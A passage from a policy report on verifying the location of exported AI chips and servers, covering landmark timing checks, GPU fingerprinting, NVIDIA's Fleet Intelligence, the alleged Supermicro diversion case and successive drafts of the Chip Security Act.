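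Landmark operators can tighten the circles further by learning how fast signals usually travel on local routes. In the method IAPS favours, only about 95 percent of past measurements fall within the estimated distance, so the result is less certain than with the simple formula. IAPS therefore advises investigating only after suspicious readings have persisted for hours or days.

Server makers could share one network of landmarks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 would give good accuracy worldwide. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which large server makers could easily afford. If so few landmarks are enough, that comes to at least $5,000 to $25,000 a year for each one.

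Customers may object more strongly to being tracked. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that takes the measurement itself and reports only that it is in a permitted area. A server maker could also add a receiver for authenticated satellite positioning, which IAPS suggests for sites near borders. The customer would have to install an antenna, since satellite signals rarely reach inside a data centre.

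### The check locates the key

A key in the BMC shows only where the BMC is. A key inside the accelerator avoids this problem, but most accelerators cannot run the network protocol themselves, so the server's host processor runs it for them. IAPS says that the host should only pass on messages that the accelerator has signed, and should never be able to copy the accelerator's key or sign in its place.

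Researchers have tried to identify accelerators without a designer's key by using small differences between individual chips. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, wrote a program in which a GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs between GPUs. Each random number given to the program as input also produces a different pattern, so an owner cannot just record one answer and repeat it.

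Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 NVIDIA H200s, with two input numbers and ten runs of each. They registered eight of the ten runs and tried to match the other two to them. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time, and the better match of two runs identified it every time. But 24 chips are a small sample, and Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the patterns survive years of use, transport and changes in temperature.

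A server maker could register these fingerprints during the tests it already runs before shipping a rack. A weekly check over five years would need about 260 input numbers. At eight runs of 2.9 seconds per number, registration would take about 100 minutes per accelerator, and all the accelerators in a rack could be registered at once. Chips from Korean or other designers would need their own versions of the program, which would be hard to write for a chip that runs only code produced by its designer's software.

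Fingerprints are much worse for locating an accelerator. If the running time of 2.9 seconds varies by just 1 percent, the 29-millisecond difference is equivalent to 2,900 kilometres of extra distance. It would be better for the landmark to time the BMC's short replies and request the fingerprint separately. This would show where the server is and that the registered accelerator answered through it some seconds later, which is weaker than showing that both are in the same place.

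Alpay and Alpay use another kind of fingerprint, based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different areas of memory. The fingerprint barely changed during six hours at full load. They argue that combining it with network timing prevents another machine from answering on the accelerator's behalf. In their tests, however, they measured distances over the host's network connection and took the fingerprint with a separate program, so the location result still applied to the host. They also compared fingerprints from only two GPUs, of different models, and rely on earlier research to claim that chips of the same model can be told apart.

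The method may be more immediately useful for checking which accelerator model is in the machine. The H200's processing units split into two groups of 66 and the B200's into two groups of 74, while the V100's show no split. A server maker or auditor could use this to detect a mislabeled accelerator.

### NVIDIA's location software

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence shows what the chip designer can add. A program on the host collects information about the accelerators and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service. According to NVIDIA, each accelerator signs measurements of its firmware and configuration with a certificate stored on the device, and NVIDIA compares the measurements with the expected values daily or on request. The software estimates location from the delay in communicating with servers that NVIDIA runs, as The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip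 smuggling* reported before the software was released.

A server maker can copy the program and the landmarks, but it cannot produce the accelerator's signature. Fleet Intelligence gives an auditor evidence about a particular accelerator, whereas a BMC check provides evidence about a particular server, along with an unsigned list of its contents.

The software began as an optional tool for managing data centres and became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November NVIDIA announced, without giving a start date, that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the announcement was part of a wider compliance overhaul and came a day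 before NVIDIA's chief executive was due to face Congress over reports that advanced chips had reached China.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the millions customers have installed. The program on the host can only read information, so it cannot switch off a GPU that fails a check.

Fleet Intelligence monitors the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but offers signed verification only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Researchers have shown that an H100 can take part in a location check, so NVIDIA may be able to extend signed verification to Hopper. Until it does, a BMC update from Dell or Supermicro could at least provide a signed location for Hopper servers already in use.

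### What needs the designer

A server maker cannot add a secret key to a finished accelerator. The chip designer has to build support for a key into the silicon and arrange for each chip to receive its own during manufacturing. Even then, the key is not perfectly safe. Tee and Happel note that NVIDIA did not design its protected computing mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, and they give this as their reason for studying fingerprints.

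Changes to accelerator firmware need the designer's signature too, but they can be small. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer and co-author of the flexHEG study, told AI Frontiers that adding location checks would not be much work for NVIDIA. If the designer cooperates, a firmware update is therefore a better solution than anything on the server's board.

Some restrictions work properly only inside the accelerator. Firmware could make a chip stop unless it regularly receives a new authorisation, and the chip itself could limit its speed or the number of other chips it connects to. A server maker can imitate these limits by reducing the power, blocking the network or shutting down the machine. But its controls affect a server's lawful and unlawful uses alike, and they stop working when the accelerator is moved to another server.

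Changing the chips would also be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would take one to four years to add governance hardware to all the leading accelerators, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a total of roughly four to eight years. A server maker could update its BMC firmware much sooner.

### Keeping accelerators with their servers

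The main weakness of a server-level check is that an owner can leave the server in an approved data centre and use its accelerators elsewhere. This is easier with a card for a standard expansion slot, which fits many ordinary servers, than with a module for an eight-accelerator board, which needs a matching board. In NVIDIA's latest racks, the accelerators share a board with the host processors, and IAPS notes that putting the two close together makes the check more secure.

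This helps least with the newer accelerators from Korean designers and start-ups, which are the best reason for binding server makers. Several of them are standard cards, the easiest kind to move, while the integrated boards are NVIDIA's.

**Binding the accelerator to the board.** The server maker can record which accelerators belong in a server and program the firmware to reject any others. This would reveal an unregistered replacement, but the original accelerator would still work in a machine without the restriction. To prevent that, the accelerator would have to check the board before starting up, and only the chip designer can add such a check.

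The burden falls mainly on repairs. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year observed at the US supercomputing centre, a company with 100,000 accelerators would replace about 450 a year, and somebody would have to register each new one. If each registration took a day, the company would lose 450 accelerator-days of work a year, or little more than 0.001 percent of its capacity. Keeping a registration service available for as long as the servers are in use, including after a server maker has stopped supporting them, would be a greater burden.

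A **sealed enclosure** could hold the accelerators, the board and the key together, so that nobody could remove an accelerator without leaving evidence or destroying the key. Checking the server's key would then also locate the accelerators. Of the options open to a server maker acting alone, this is the closest to a key on the chip.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes an enclosure around one or several AI chips that wipes its keys if someone tampers with it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses enclosures that derive a key from their own physical structure, so that damage changes the key. Petrie and Aarne think visible evidence of tampering is enough for checking past behaviour. To guarantee how an owner will use an accelerator in future, they want tampering to disable it permanently.

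Developing an enclosure would take an estimated one to three years and two to ten person-years of work. At least one company, TamperSec, is working on enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment notice by jonathan h. The finished product would have to work with liquid cooling and fit standard racks. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a cost increase of about 5 percent would become a significant burden if regulation required the feature. For a GPU server at the average price of $170,200, that is about $8,500.

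Maintenance may be a bigger problem than the purchase price. Replacing one faulty accelerator would require opening an enclosure designed to react to being opened. The server maker could send authorised staff to reseal it, which is slow in remote places, or exchange the whole unit and repair it elsewhere, which requires a stock of very expensive spares.

A retrofit could extend the approach to existing machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a location device fitted beside chips already in use. It estimates that development would take one to two years, and production and installation about another year. Somebody would first have to find the chips, so this suits known data centres far better than smuggled hardware. Petrie and Aarne warn that a retrofitted part may be easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator than one the designer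 built in, so they propose an enclosure.

**Inspection.** Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site visits as highly effective but recommend them mainly for high-risk exports because the visits take a lot of labour. Fixed cameras or live video tours cost less, though they are easier to stage. An auditor can make staging harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code during the call.

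Under Avellar and Grunewald's third proposal, inspectors would not have to travel. BIS would choose accelerators at random and ask the owners to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had moved a chip to another country would struggle to get it back in time. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and BIS might have to lend replacement chips. They suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The scheme would be awkward for sealed servers, because an owner could not remove one accelerator and would have to send the whole unit.

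All these inspections depend on a list of what should be there. Existing recordkeeping rules generally do not require data centres to keep inventory logs, but a server maker could supply the list from its factory tests. An inspector could then go beyond checking serial-number labels, which can be forged, and run a fingerprint program on a sample of the accelerators. The program takes 2.9 seconds, but that would not matter here because the inspector, standing next to the machine, would already know its location.

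## What server makers must do today, and what the smuggling cases show

An American company that exports an AI server already has to work out what it is selling, who will use it and whether BIS must approve the sale. These duties don't require a security feature in the hardware. They produce most of the records that show where a server was supposed to go, and an inspector would need them to know which machines to look for.

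### Duties on the exporter

| Duty | What the server maker does | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decides whether the server belongs in 4A090 or a .z paragraph | Whether the company knew that the server was a controlled item |
| Licensing | Applies to BIS if the destination, buyer or end use requires it | What the company told BIS about the buyer and its plans |
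| Invoice (section 758.6) | Prints the ECCN and a notice that US law limits resale | Whether the buyer knew about the controls |
| Electronic export filing (section 758.1(g)(5)) | Reports the shipment's value, recipient and destination, and marks ".z" where it applies | Which companies shipped AI servers, and to whom |
| Recordkeeping | Keeps orders, invoices and correspondence, generally for five years | Which customer bought a particular machine |
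| Warning signs | Looks into anything suspicious before shipping | What the staff asked and how the customer answered |

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the invoice and filing duties to AI servers. The ".z" mark lets officials find AI servers in the export data without searching through the many ordinary machines with encryption that an entry such as 5A002 also covers.

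The filing has two gaps. It does not require serial numbers, so only the server maker's own records link a particular machine to a particular shipment. It is also required only for goods leaving the United States. If a company sends a server to its own warehouse in Taiwan and later sends it on to Malaysia, the second shipment may need a US licence but does not need a US filing. A Taiwanese contract manufacturer that ships from its own factory may never file anything in the United States.

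Whether a server maker needs a licence depends on the buyer as well as the destination. BIS reviews applications case by case for the five countries it added in November 2026, which include Malaysia and Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). BIS's new control on data centres also requires chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in China or another country under a US arms embargo directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

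Responding to warning signs, which BIS calls "red flags", requires more judgement than any other duty. An exporter that notices one must inquire before shipping. If the answers don't resolve the concern, it should hold the shipment or ask BIS for a licence. Not asking doesn't protect the exporter, because "knowledge" under the EAR does not require certainty. A company that ships anyway risks a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the sale, and a person who deliberately breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

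In May 2025 BIS published guidance on the diversion of AI chips and products that contain them. Its warning signs include a customer that bought no such hardware before the October 2022 controls, and a data centre that cannot show it has the power, cooling and space for the servers.

Power is the easier of these to check with arithmetic. Suppose an AI server costs $400,000 and draws 10 kilowatts. A customer that spends $2.5 billion gets 6,250 servers, which need 62.5 megawatts before cooling. Few buildings have a grid connection that large, and the server maker can ask the electricity company or the landlord to confirm that the customer has one.

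Server makers depend on chip designers even for some of this paperwork, because BIS may have to ask the designer for a chip's performance density. A hardware mandate could use the same arrangement for other facts a server maker lacks, such as whether an accelerator's serial number is genuine.

All these duties fall on whoever exports the server. If a server maker sells a machine to a reseller in Texas, and the reseller sends it abroad a month later, the reseller has to classify it, file the export data and apply for any licence required. The server maker has broken the law only if it knew that an illegal export would follow.

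### The case against three people linked to Supermicro

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert Supermicro servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and was a board member and senior vice-president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the main allegations, which remain unproven against Liaw and Chang.

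Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they went on to China. Neither the defendants nor Supermicro had a licence to send them there.

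Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. According to the Department of Justice, at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers, equal to a fifth of Company-1's total purchases, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The servers contained NVIDIA's H100, H200 and B200 accelerators, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment.

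As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and started audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed, and that Chang helped manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all the servers. If that is true, the compliance staff were right to check for data-centre space but accepted false leases as evidence of it.

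In the August 2025 audit, Supermicro's staff recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the machines on display were dummies, non-working copies that the defendants had put in a rented warehouse after the real servers had left for China. KION, a Californian news station, reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for while Sun supplied photos and videos of the dummies.

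In December 2025 the Commerce Department arranged its own inspection. The day before, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies by loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

An auditor cannot tell a dummy server from a working one by counting boxes and labels. One who had asked to see a few machines switched on would have found the problem within minutes.

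Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Three match the original charges of conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The fourth was obstruction of justice, according to Patel (2026) in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Sun must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask for it, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027.

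His plea does not establish what Liaw or Chang did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027, according to EconoTimes. Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors say he lives in Taiwan, which has no extradition treaty with the United States.

Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said that the alleged conduct broke company policy and that the individuals had deceived the company. Supermicro cut its ties with all three, and Liaw resigned from the board. The independent directors hired a law firm and forensic accountants to examine the alleged conduct and Supermicro's trade compliance programme. In August the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

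Supermicro still has legal problems. Patel reports that it received a grand jury subpoena, a demand for evidence that does not accuse the recipient of anything. In November shareholders sued, alleging that a former business development executive had ignored the smuggling, according to ServerNews' *Акционеры подали иск против Supermicro* (2026). The company also pleaded guilty in 2006 in an export-control case over computer parts that reached Iran (Fortune, 2026), so there is precedent for holding the server maker itself responsible and not just its employees.

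### Cases in Taiwan and elsewhere in the United States

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, indicted nine people over 130 servers with NVIDIA's B300 accelerators. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China, which would amount to 592 accelerators at the usual eight per server. The case is much smaller than the Supermicro one, but Taiwan's courts can try people whom the United States would struggle to arrest. Many of the contract manufacturers that a US mandate would have trouble reaching are in Taiwan.

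On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China by using false paperwork and shipping them through third countries. In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleges that Lui's customer was the Chinese government. The official also thanks private-sector partners for their help, so at least one company probably contributed to the investigation.

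Smugglers have also found ways to get around particular records. In a Tampa case, prosecutors allege that the buyer was a supposed property company that had never completed a property deal. In Los Angeles, they describe shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore. The papers looked valid when the goods left because neither destination required a licence at the time. A warehouse in Houston allegedly replaced NVIDIA's markings with labels for a brand that does not exist.

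EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five US cases, including the Supermicro one. Some have pleaded guilty, but in one case a court excluded key evidence, so good records do not guarantee a conviction. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, three people in another prosecution allegedly tried to get millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand. A smuggler may therefore look like an ordinary domestic customer, to whom a server maker can legally sell without most export checks.

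### Trackers in server shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had also secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments that they thought were likely to end up in China. People in the industry told Reuters about trackers in shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers containing NVIDIA and AMD chips. One shipment of Dell servers in 2024 had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

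A tracker has its own battery and radio, so unlike a location check that runs on the server, it keeps working while the server is in a crate. But the battery runs out, and investigators have to suspect a shipment before they can track it. Smugglers also know about the trackers. Reuters cited court papers in which one alleged smuggler told another to look carefully for them on servers from Quanta. Repacking servers in plain boxes, as Company-1 allegedly did, would also remove any tracker in the original packaging.

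A server maker could put a tracker openly in every crate. Smugglers would easily find and remove it, but if it stopped reporting in transit, the server maker would have a reason to call the customer that week instead of waiting months for an audit.

### How far to trust server makers as enforcers

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues that the Supermicro case exposes the limits of industry self-policing, and also calls it a major success for law enforcement (FDD, 2026). Both can be true, but the first point suggests giving server makers less responsibility, while the second suggests building on the records they already keep.

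One reason to distrust server makers to police their own sales is that blocking an order loses them revenue. The $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in spring 2025 equaled about a tenth of Supermicro's sales from July to September that year. A compliance officer who holds up orders of that size reduces colleagues' sales, and in this case one of those colleagues had co-founded the company and sat on its board. Smaller server makers might find it even harder to hold up orders, since a single customer can account for much of their business.

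If one server maker refuses a doubtful customer, a competitor may accept the order, and the first company will have lost a sale without stopping the purchase. An exporter is supposed to look into warning signs, but it has no power to search a warehouse or demand bank records, so it must rely largely on what the customer chooses to show it.

The best counterargument is that the checks forced the alleged conspirators to leave evidence. They moved serial-number stickers because an inspector could compare the numbers with a list. They needed dummy servers because the compliance staff wanted to count the servers, and leases because the staff had asked where the servers would run. Every extra deception involved more people and more messages, and a surveillance camera recorded Sun with a hair dryer during one of them.

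Legal exposure also helped. Sun faced a long prison sentence and has agreed to testify. Supermicro is under pressure to show that its controls work, and its directors are paying outsiders to examine them. None of this would happen among small brokers who trade loose chips, keep no records and have no reputation to lose.

But these records did more to help prosecutors than to keep servers out of China. The first charges came in March 2026, about two years after the alleged sales began. The Department of Justice names the FBI, BIS and its own national security lawyers as the investigators and does not mention a tip from Supermicro. Good records would also make a case easier to prove, so the known cases may make record-keeping look more effective than it is. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China through 2025 is more than twice the amount that indictments and press investigations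 account for.

Server makers therefore look more dependable at keeping records than at judging their own customers. A mandate could require them to fit the hardware and register each machine, while someone outside the company receives the location-check results and decides when to act. If Supermicro's own staff had received those results, a senior executive could have tried to explain away a worrying one, just as Liaw allegedly tried to get the holds removed.

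### What a built-in check would have changed

If every server had carried a secret key on its board and had been able to respond to a location check, the clearest difference would have been at the audit in August 2025. The auditor could have picked some machines, connected them to power and had each one sign a random number, which a dummy could not have done. Moving the stickers would not have helped, because the key would have identified the server.

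The auditor would not have needed to test all 2,107 machines. If a share *f* of them are fake, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no fakes is approximately

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If one machine in ten is fake, a sample of 30 will miss every fake only about 4 percent of the time. If they are all fake, as prosecutors allege, checking one is enough. The auditor has to choose the sample, because a customer could keep a few genuine servers and show only those.

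A corrupt or absent auditor is harder to deal with. The servers could report over the internet to BIS or to a landmark server, so that the check doesn't depend on trusting the person in the warehouse. The landmark would have to time the reply as well as check its signature, to rule out a data centre in China, as in the Hainan example. A signature alone would not rule this out, because a genuine server there could also sign the challenge.

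The result would have been much less clear if the servers had not replied at all. Company-1 claimed to be storing the servers, and stored servers are switched off, so the smugglers could have pointed to the warehouse and said that the data centre wasn't ready. A check that treats a missing reply as harmless would not have detected the smuggling.

Silence should still have become suspicious quite quickly, because storing AI servers is expensive. A $400,000 server that loses its value evenly over five years loses about $6,700 a month. For 2,107 servers, that is about $14 million a month, which few honest customers would accept for long.

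A mandate could therefore require each server to respond from its declared address by a deadline, such as 60 days after delivery, and could bar the server maker from selling more to that customer until all of them had. If Company-1's first large orders in 2024 had also gone to China, this rule could have stopped the sales well before the $510 million of shipments in spring 2025. Customers with real construction delays would need a way to get an extension, preferably after an inspector had switched on a few of the stored servers.

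A smuggler could try to meet the deadline by running each server briefly at an approved site and then shipping it. At 10 kilowatts each, 100 servers need a megawatt, so the smuggler would have to rent a small data centre and process the servers in batches. This would take time and money but is quite possible. Regular checks after the first one would reveal that the servers had stopped responding, although by then they might already be in China.

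A location check would do little about a machine that has already reached China. The new owner can disconnect the management port and block the rest of the network traffic, and the server will keep working unless its firmware requires regular approval. Investigators would learn that a server was missing and who had bought it, but not which Chinese data centre it was in. This information would still have been valuable for Supermicro, because the alleged scheme depended on one customer buying repeatedly.

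A key on the board would have changed little of the other evidence, because it does not show whether a lease is genuine or who really owns Company-1. The new licence requirement for Southeast Asia could help more. If Company-1 was in one of the listed countries, BIS would now have to approve its orders in advance. But the official reading the application could see the same false lease, so BIS should require a successful check on the first batch before the second can ship.

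The cases are weaker evidence for choosing server makers over chip designers. The accelerators in the Supermicro, Keelung and Houston cases came from NVIDIA, which could have provided a better check inside the chip. Server makers could have offered a quicker update to the models they already sold.

The Supermicro case also suits a server-level check unusually well, because the smugglers allegedly moved complete servers, so a key on the board would have travelled with the accelerators. If such checks became common, smugglers would have more reason to send the accelerators to China without the servers.

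## Laws that hold the assembler responsible for a component

The Commerce Department could apply the Chip Security Act, the main hardware mandate before Congress, to server makers. Every version of the bill covers computers as well as chips, and none assigns the required work to the chip's designer. Still, the bill's supporters usually present it as a duty on chip companies. FDD Action's *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), from the advocacy arm of the think tank FDD, describes a bill that would bind "advanced chip manufacturers", and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) refers to chipmakers.

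Other US laws already hold the company that assembles a product responsible for a part inside it, because the part's maker is out of reach. The main examples concern cars, radio equipment and federal purchases. Unlike a hardware mandate, these laws mostly require the assembler to leave the part out.

### Which servers the Chip Security Act covers

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a July draft, softened the Senate version. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a longer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill.

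| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, July 2025 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries for computers | 4A090, 4A003.z and similar entries | The same | 4A090, 5A002.z, related .z entries and similar items |
| What the server needs | Location verification fitted before export | A mechanism that implements location verification | A mechanism that can reliably show illegal diversion |
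| Deadline after the bill becomes law | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Who must report diversion | Licence holders | Licence holders | Left to the Commerce Department |
| Would an audit be enough? | Probably not | Probably | Yes, if the department accepts it |

Both 2025 texts list 4A003.z, which covers AI servers that are also fast at scientific arithmetic. They don't list 5A002.z or 5A992.z, which can cover a server because of its encryption. The texts apply to such a server only through a clause that adds entries "substantially similar" to the listed ones. The Commerce Department would have a good argument that these entries qualify, since all the .z paragraphs use the same chip thresholds. An exporter could answer that 5A002 is an encryption entry, and that the drafters listed two other .z paragraphs but left out 5A002.z.

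The June 2026 text mostly settles the matter. It lists 5A002.z and the "related .z" entries, which include 4A003.z and 5A992.z. Its catch-all clause is also broader than the one in the 2025 texts, because it refers to similar *items* rather than similar ECCNs. The clause might even cover a server with eight H20s, which 4A090 does not. The department would probably have to state this in a regulation, and NVIDIA would have reason to object.

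The same text excludes products that are not designed or marketed for data centres. A mass-market workstation in 5A992.z would often be exempt, even if it contains a powerful accelerator. The exemption is sensible for an engineer's desktop machine, but it gives sellers a reason to call a small server a workstation.

### Who would have to do the work

The bill attaches its requirement to the product. The Commerce Department must require a security mechanism in any covered product exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The June text leaves the department to clarify, after public comment, which "categories of persons" are subject to the requirement.

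If a server maker in California exports a server with Korean accelerators, the server needs a mechanism, just as it would with NVIDIA accelerators. The server maker is the obvious company to bind because it is the exporter. The June text therefore already allows much of what a mandate on server makers would do, provided the department writes its regulations to bind the exporter.

The department need not apply the requirement to a company that "fabricates" covered products unless the company also designs them. The drafters were presumably thinking of foundries such as TSMC. But the bill's definition of a covered product includes computers, so a contract manufacturer that builds servers to Google's or Meta's design could claim that it only fabricates. Dell would find this harder to argue because it designs many of its own servers. The regulations should limit this exemption to foundries and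 packaging companies, or state that the company specifying the server takes on the duty.

This exemption and several others in the June text limit what Congress would direct the department to do. They do not take away powers BIS already has under export control law, such as attaching conditions to a licence.

**Reporting.** Under the 2025 texts, anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export a covered product must tell BIS promptly if they learn from credible information that the product is in the wrong place, has reached the wrong user or shows signs of tampering. An exporter that needs no authorisation, such as one selling to an ordinary German company, seems to have no such duty.

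Under the June text, the department *may* require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a product is still where it should be. This is weaker than the earlier wording in one respect, because the department could decide to require nothing. If it does require reports, a missing reply is enough to trigger one, after a reasonable time for repairs. Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro case, could have kept its servers switched off for months without giving anyone credible information of diversion. Under the June text, if the department had required reports, the missing replies would have triggered one.

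The department could also keep a record of every covered product's location and user. Under the 2025 text it could demand this information only from licence holders, but under the June text it can ask anyone involved in design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security, which includes server makers and their resellers.

### Whether an audit would be enough

The wording has loosened with almost every draft. The Senate bill required products to be "outfitted" with mechanisms that implement location verification, which suggests something inside the machine. The July 2025 draft changed this to "secured by", and a company can secure a server from the outside. By August, a House version required only that the mechanism permit location verification (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The June 2026 text no longer requires location verification if the mechanism enables reliable verification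 of whether someone has diverted the product.

The acceptable mechanisms in the June text include periodic on-site audits, timing checks from a landmark server, and regular statements from a US-headquartered company that all its products are accounted for. A company that makes these statements must keep continuous control of how the hardware is operated, repaired and disposed of. Company statements would suit Google or Amazon, which could vouch for their own chips in their own data centres without changing the servers.

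A server maker could therefore satisfy a supposed hardware mandate without any new hardware or software. This is an advantage for a Korean accelerator, since an auditor needs no help from its designer. But Rehman points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so the owner can prepare for them. The defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly used dummy servers to do this.

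Audits are also slow to detect missing servers. If an inspector comes once a year and a server disappears at a random time, the loss goes unnoticed for six months on average. The alleged Supermicro shipments of spring 2025 took about three weeks, and an annual audit would have had roughly a 6 percent chance (3/52) of falling in that window. Weekly location checks would have had several chances to detect a problem.

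The June text also narrows the technical options. The department would not have to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, or any mechanism that could hinder the product's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing. A firmware update for the BMC would be acceptable. Congress probably would not be asking for sealed enclosures or servers that cannot start in the wrong country.

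The department may require stronger mechanisms later. It has two years to complete a first assessment and up to two more to impose what the assessment recommends. If the President signs the bill at the end of December 2026, the ordinary requirements are due by the end of 2027, and the department might not impose the stronger ones until the end of 2030.

The drafters anticipated that some foreign chips would fall outside the mandate. The department must assess foreign competition every year, and it may waive the Act's requirements if they place an undue burden on American companies and conflict with national security, and if existing export powers have failed to deal with a large volume of foreign chips outside the rules. The waiver thus responds to chips that the mandate misses by relaxing it for the chips it covers. Binding server makers would be a more useful first response where the missed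 chips go into servers that US law can reach, because both groups of chips would then face the same requirement.

### Where the bill stands

As of 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act is not law, but it is very likely to be part of the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported in July that a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include the Act. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk, while the Senate's remained stalled.

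Party leaders have since been negotiating a joint bill. On 10 November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still described three chip measures as candidates for "possible inclusion". Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that leaders expected to release the bill within days. Both chambers must then pass it and the President must sign it.

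Negotiators may have changed the June wording. Faisal describes the current version as requiring location tracking *or* inventory monitoring, so it probably still includes the audit option.

### What the companies say

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, objects that the mechanisms are untested. But according to a summary by Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's original sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA had privately described the tracking requirements as technically doable.

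Foster's account is one person's report of a private conversation, but NVIDIA's decision to require its own location software for some foreign customers supports it. NVIDIA would find it hard to argue that nobody can do this with its chips.

The association's objection is stronger for server-level checks. There is little public evidence of anyone running them from BMCs across thousands of servers from different makers, and NVIDIA's experience does not show whether they would work with Korean accelerators. The June text partly addresses this by calling for an assessment before the regulations and limiting the first requirements to techniques already feasible when the bill becomes law.

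Dell, Supermicro and HPE have said little in public about where the duty should fall, and their interests differ from the chip designers'. NVIDIA would pay most of the cost of a feature inside the accelerator, while whoever sold the server could easily end up paying for an audit requirement. If the bill passes, server makers can argue this point when the Commerce Department asks for comments, which it must do within nine months.

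### Three laws that keep parts out

| Law | Part that triggers it | Who answers for it | Proof | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected vehicle rule | Communications hardware, or communications and self-driving software, with Chinese or Russian links | The carmaker or importer | A declaration to BIS, with supporting records | Software from model year 2027, hardware from model year 2030 |
| FCC component decision | A radio module from a listed company | The company seeking approval for the finished device | A signed certification | Adopted in October 2025 |
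| Section 5949 | A chip from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC | Federal agencies, and their suppliers through contracts | Certification, which may rest on suppliers' own certificates | From 23 December 2027 |

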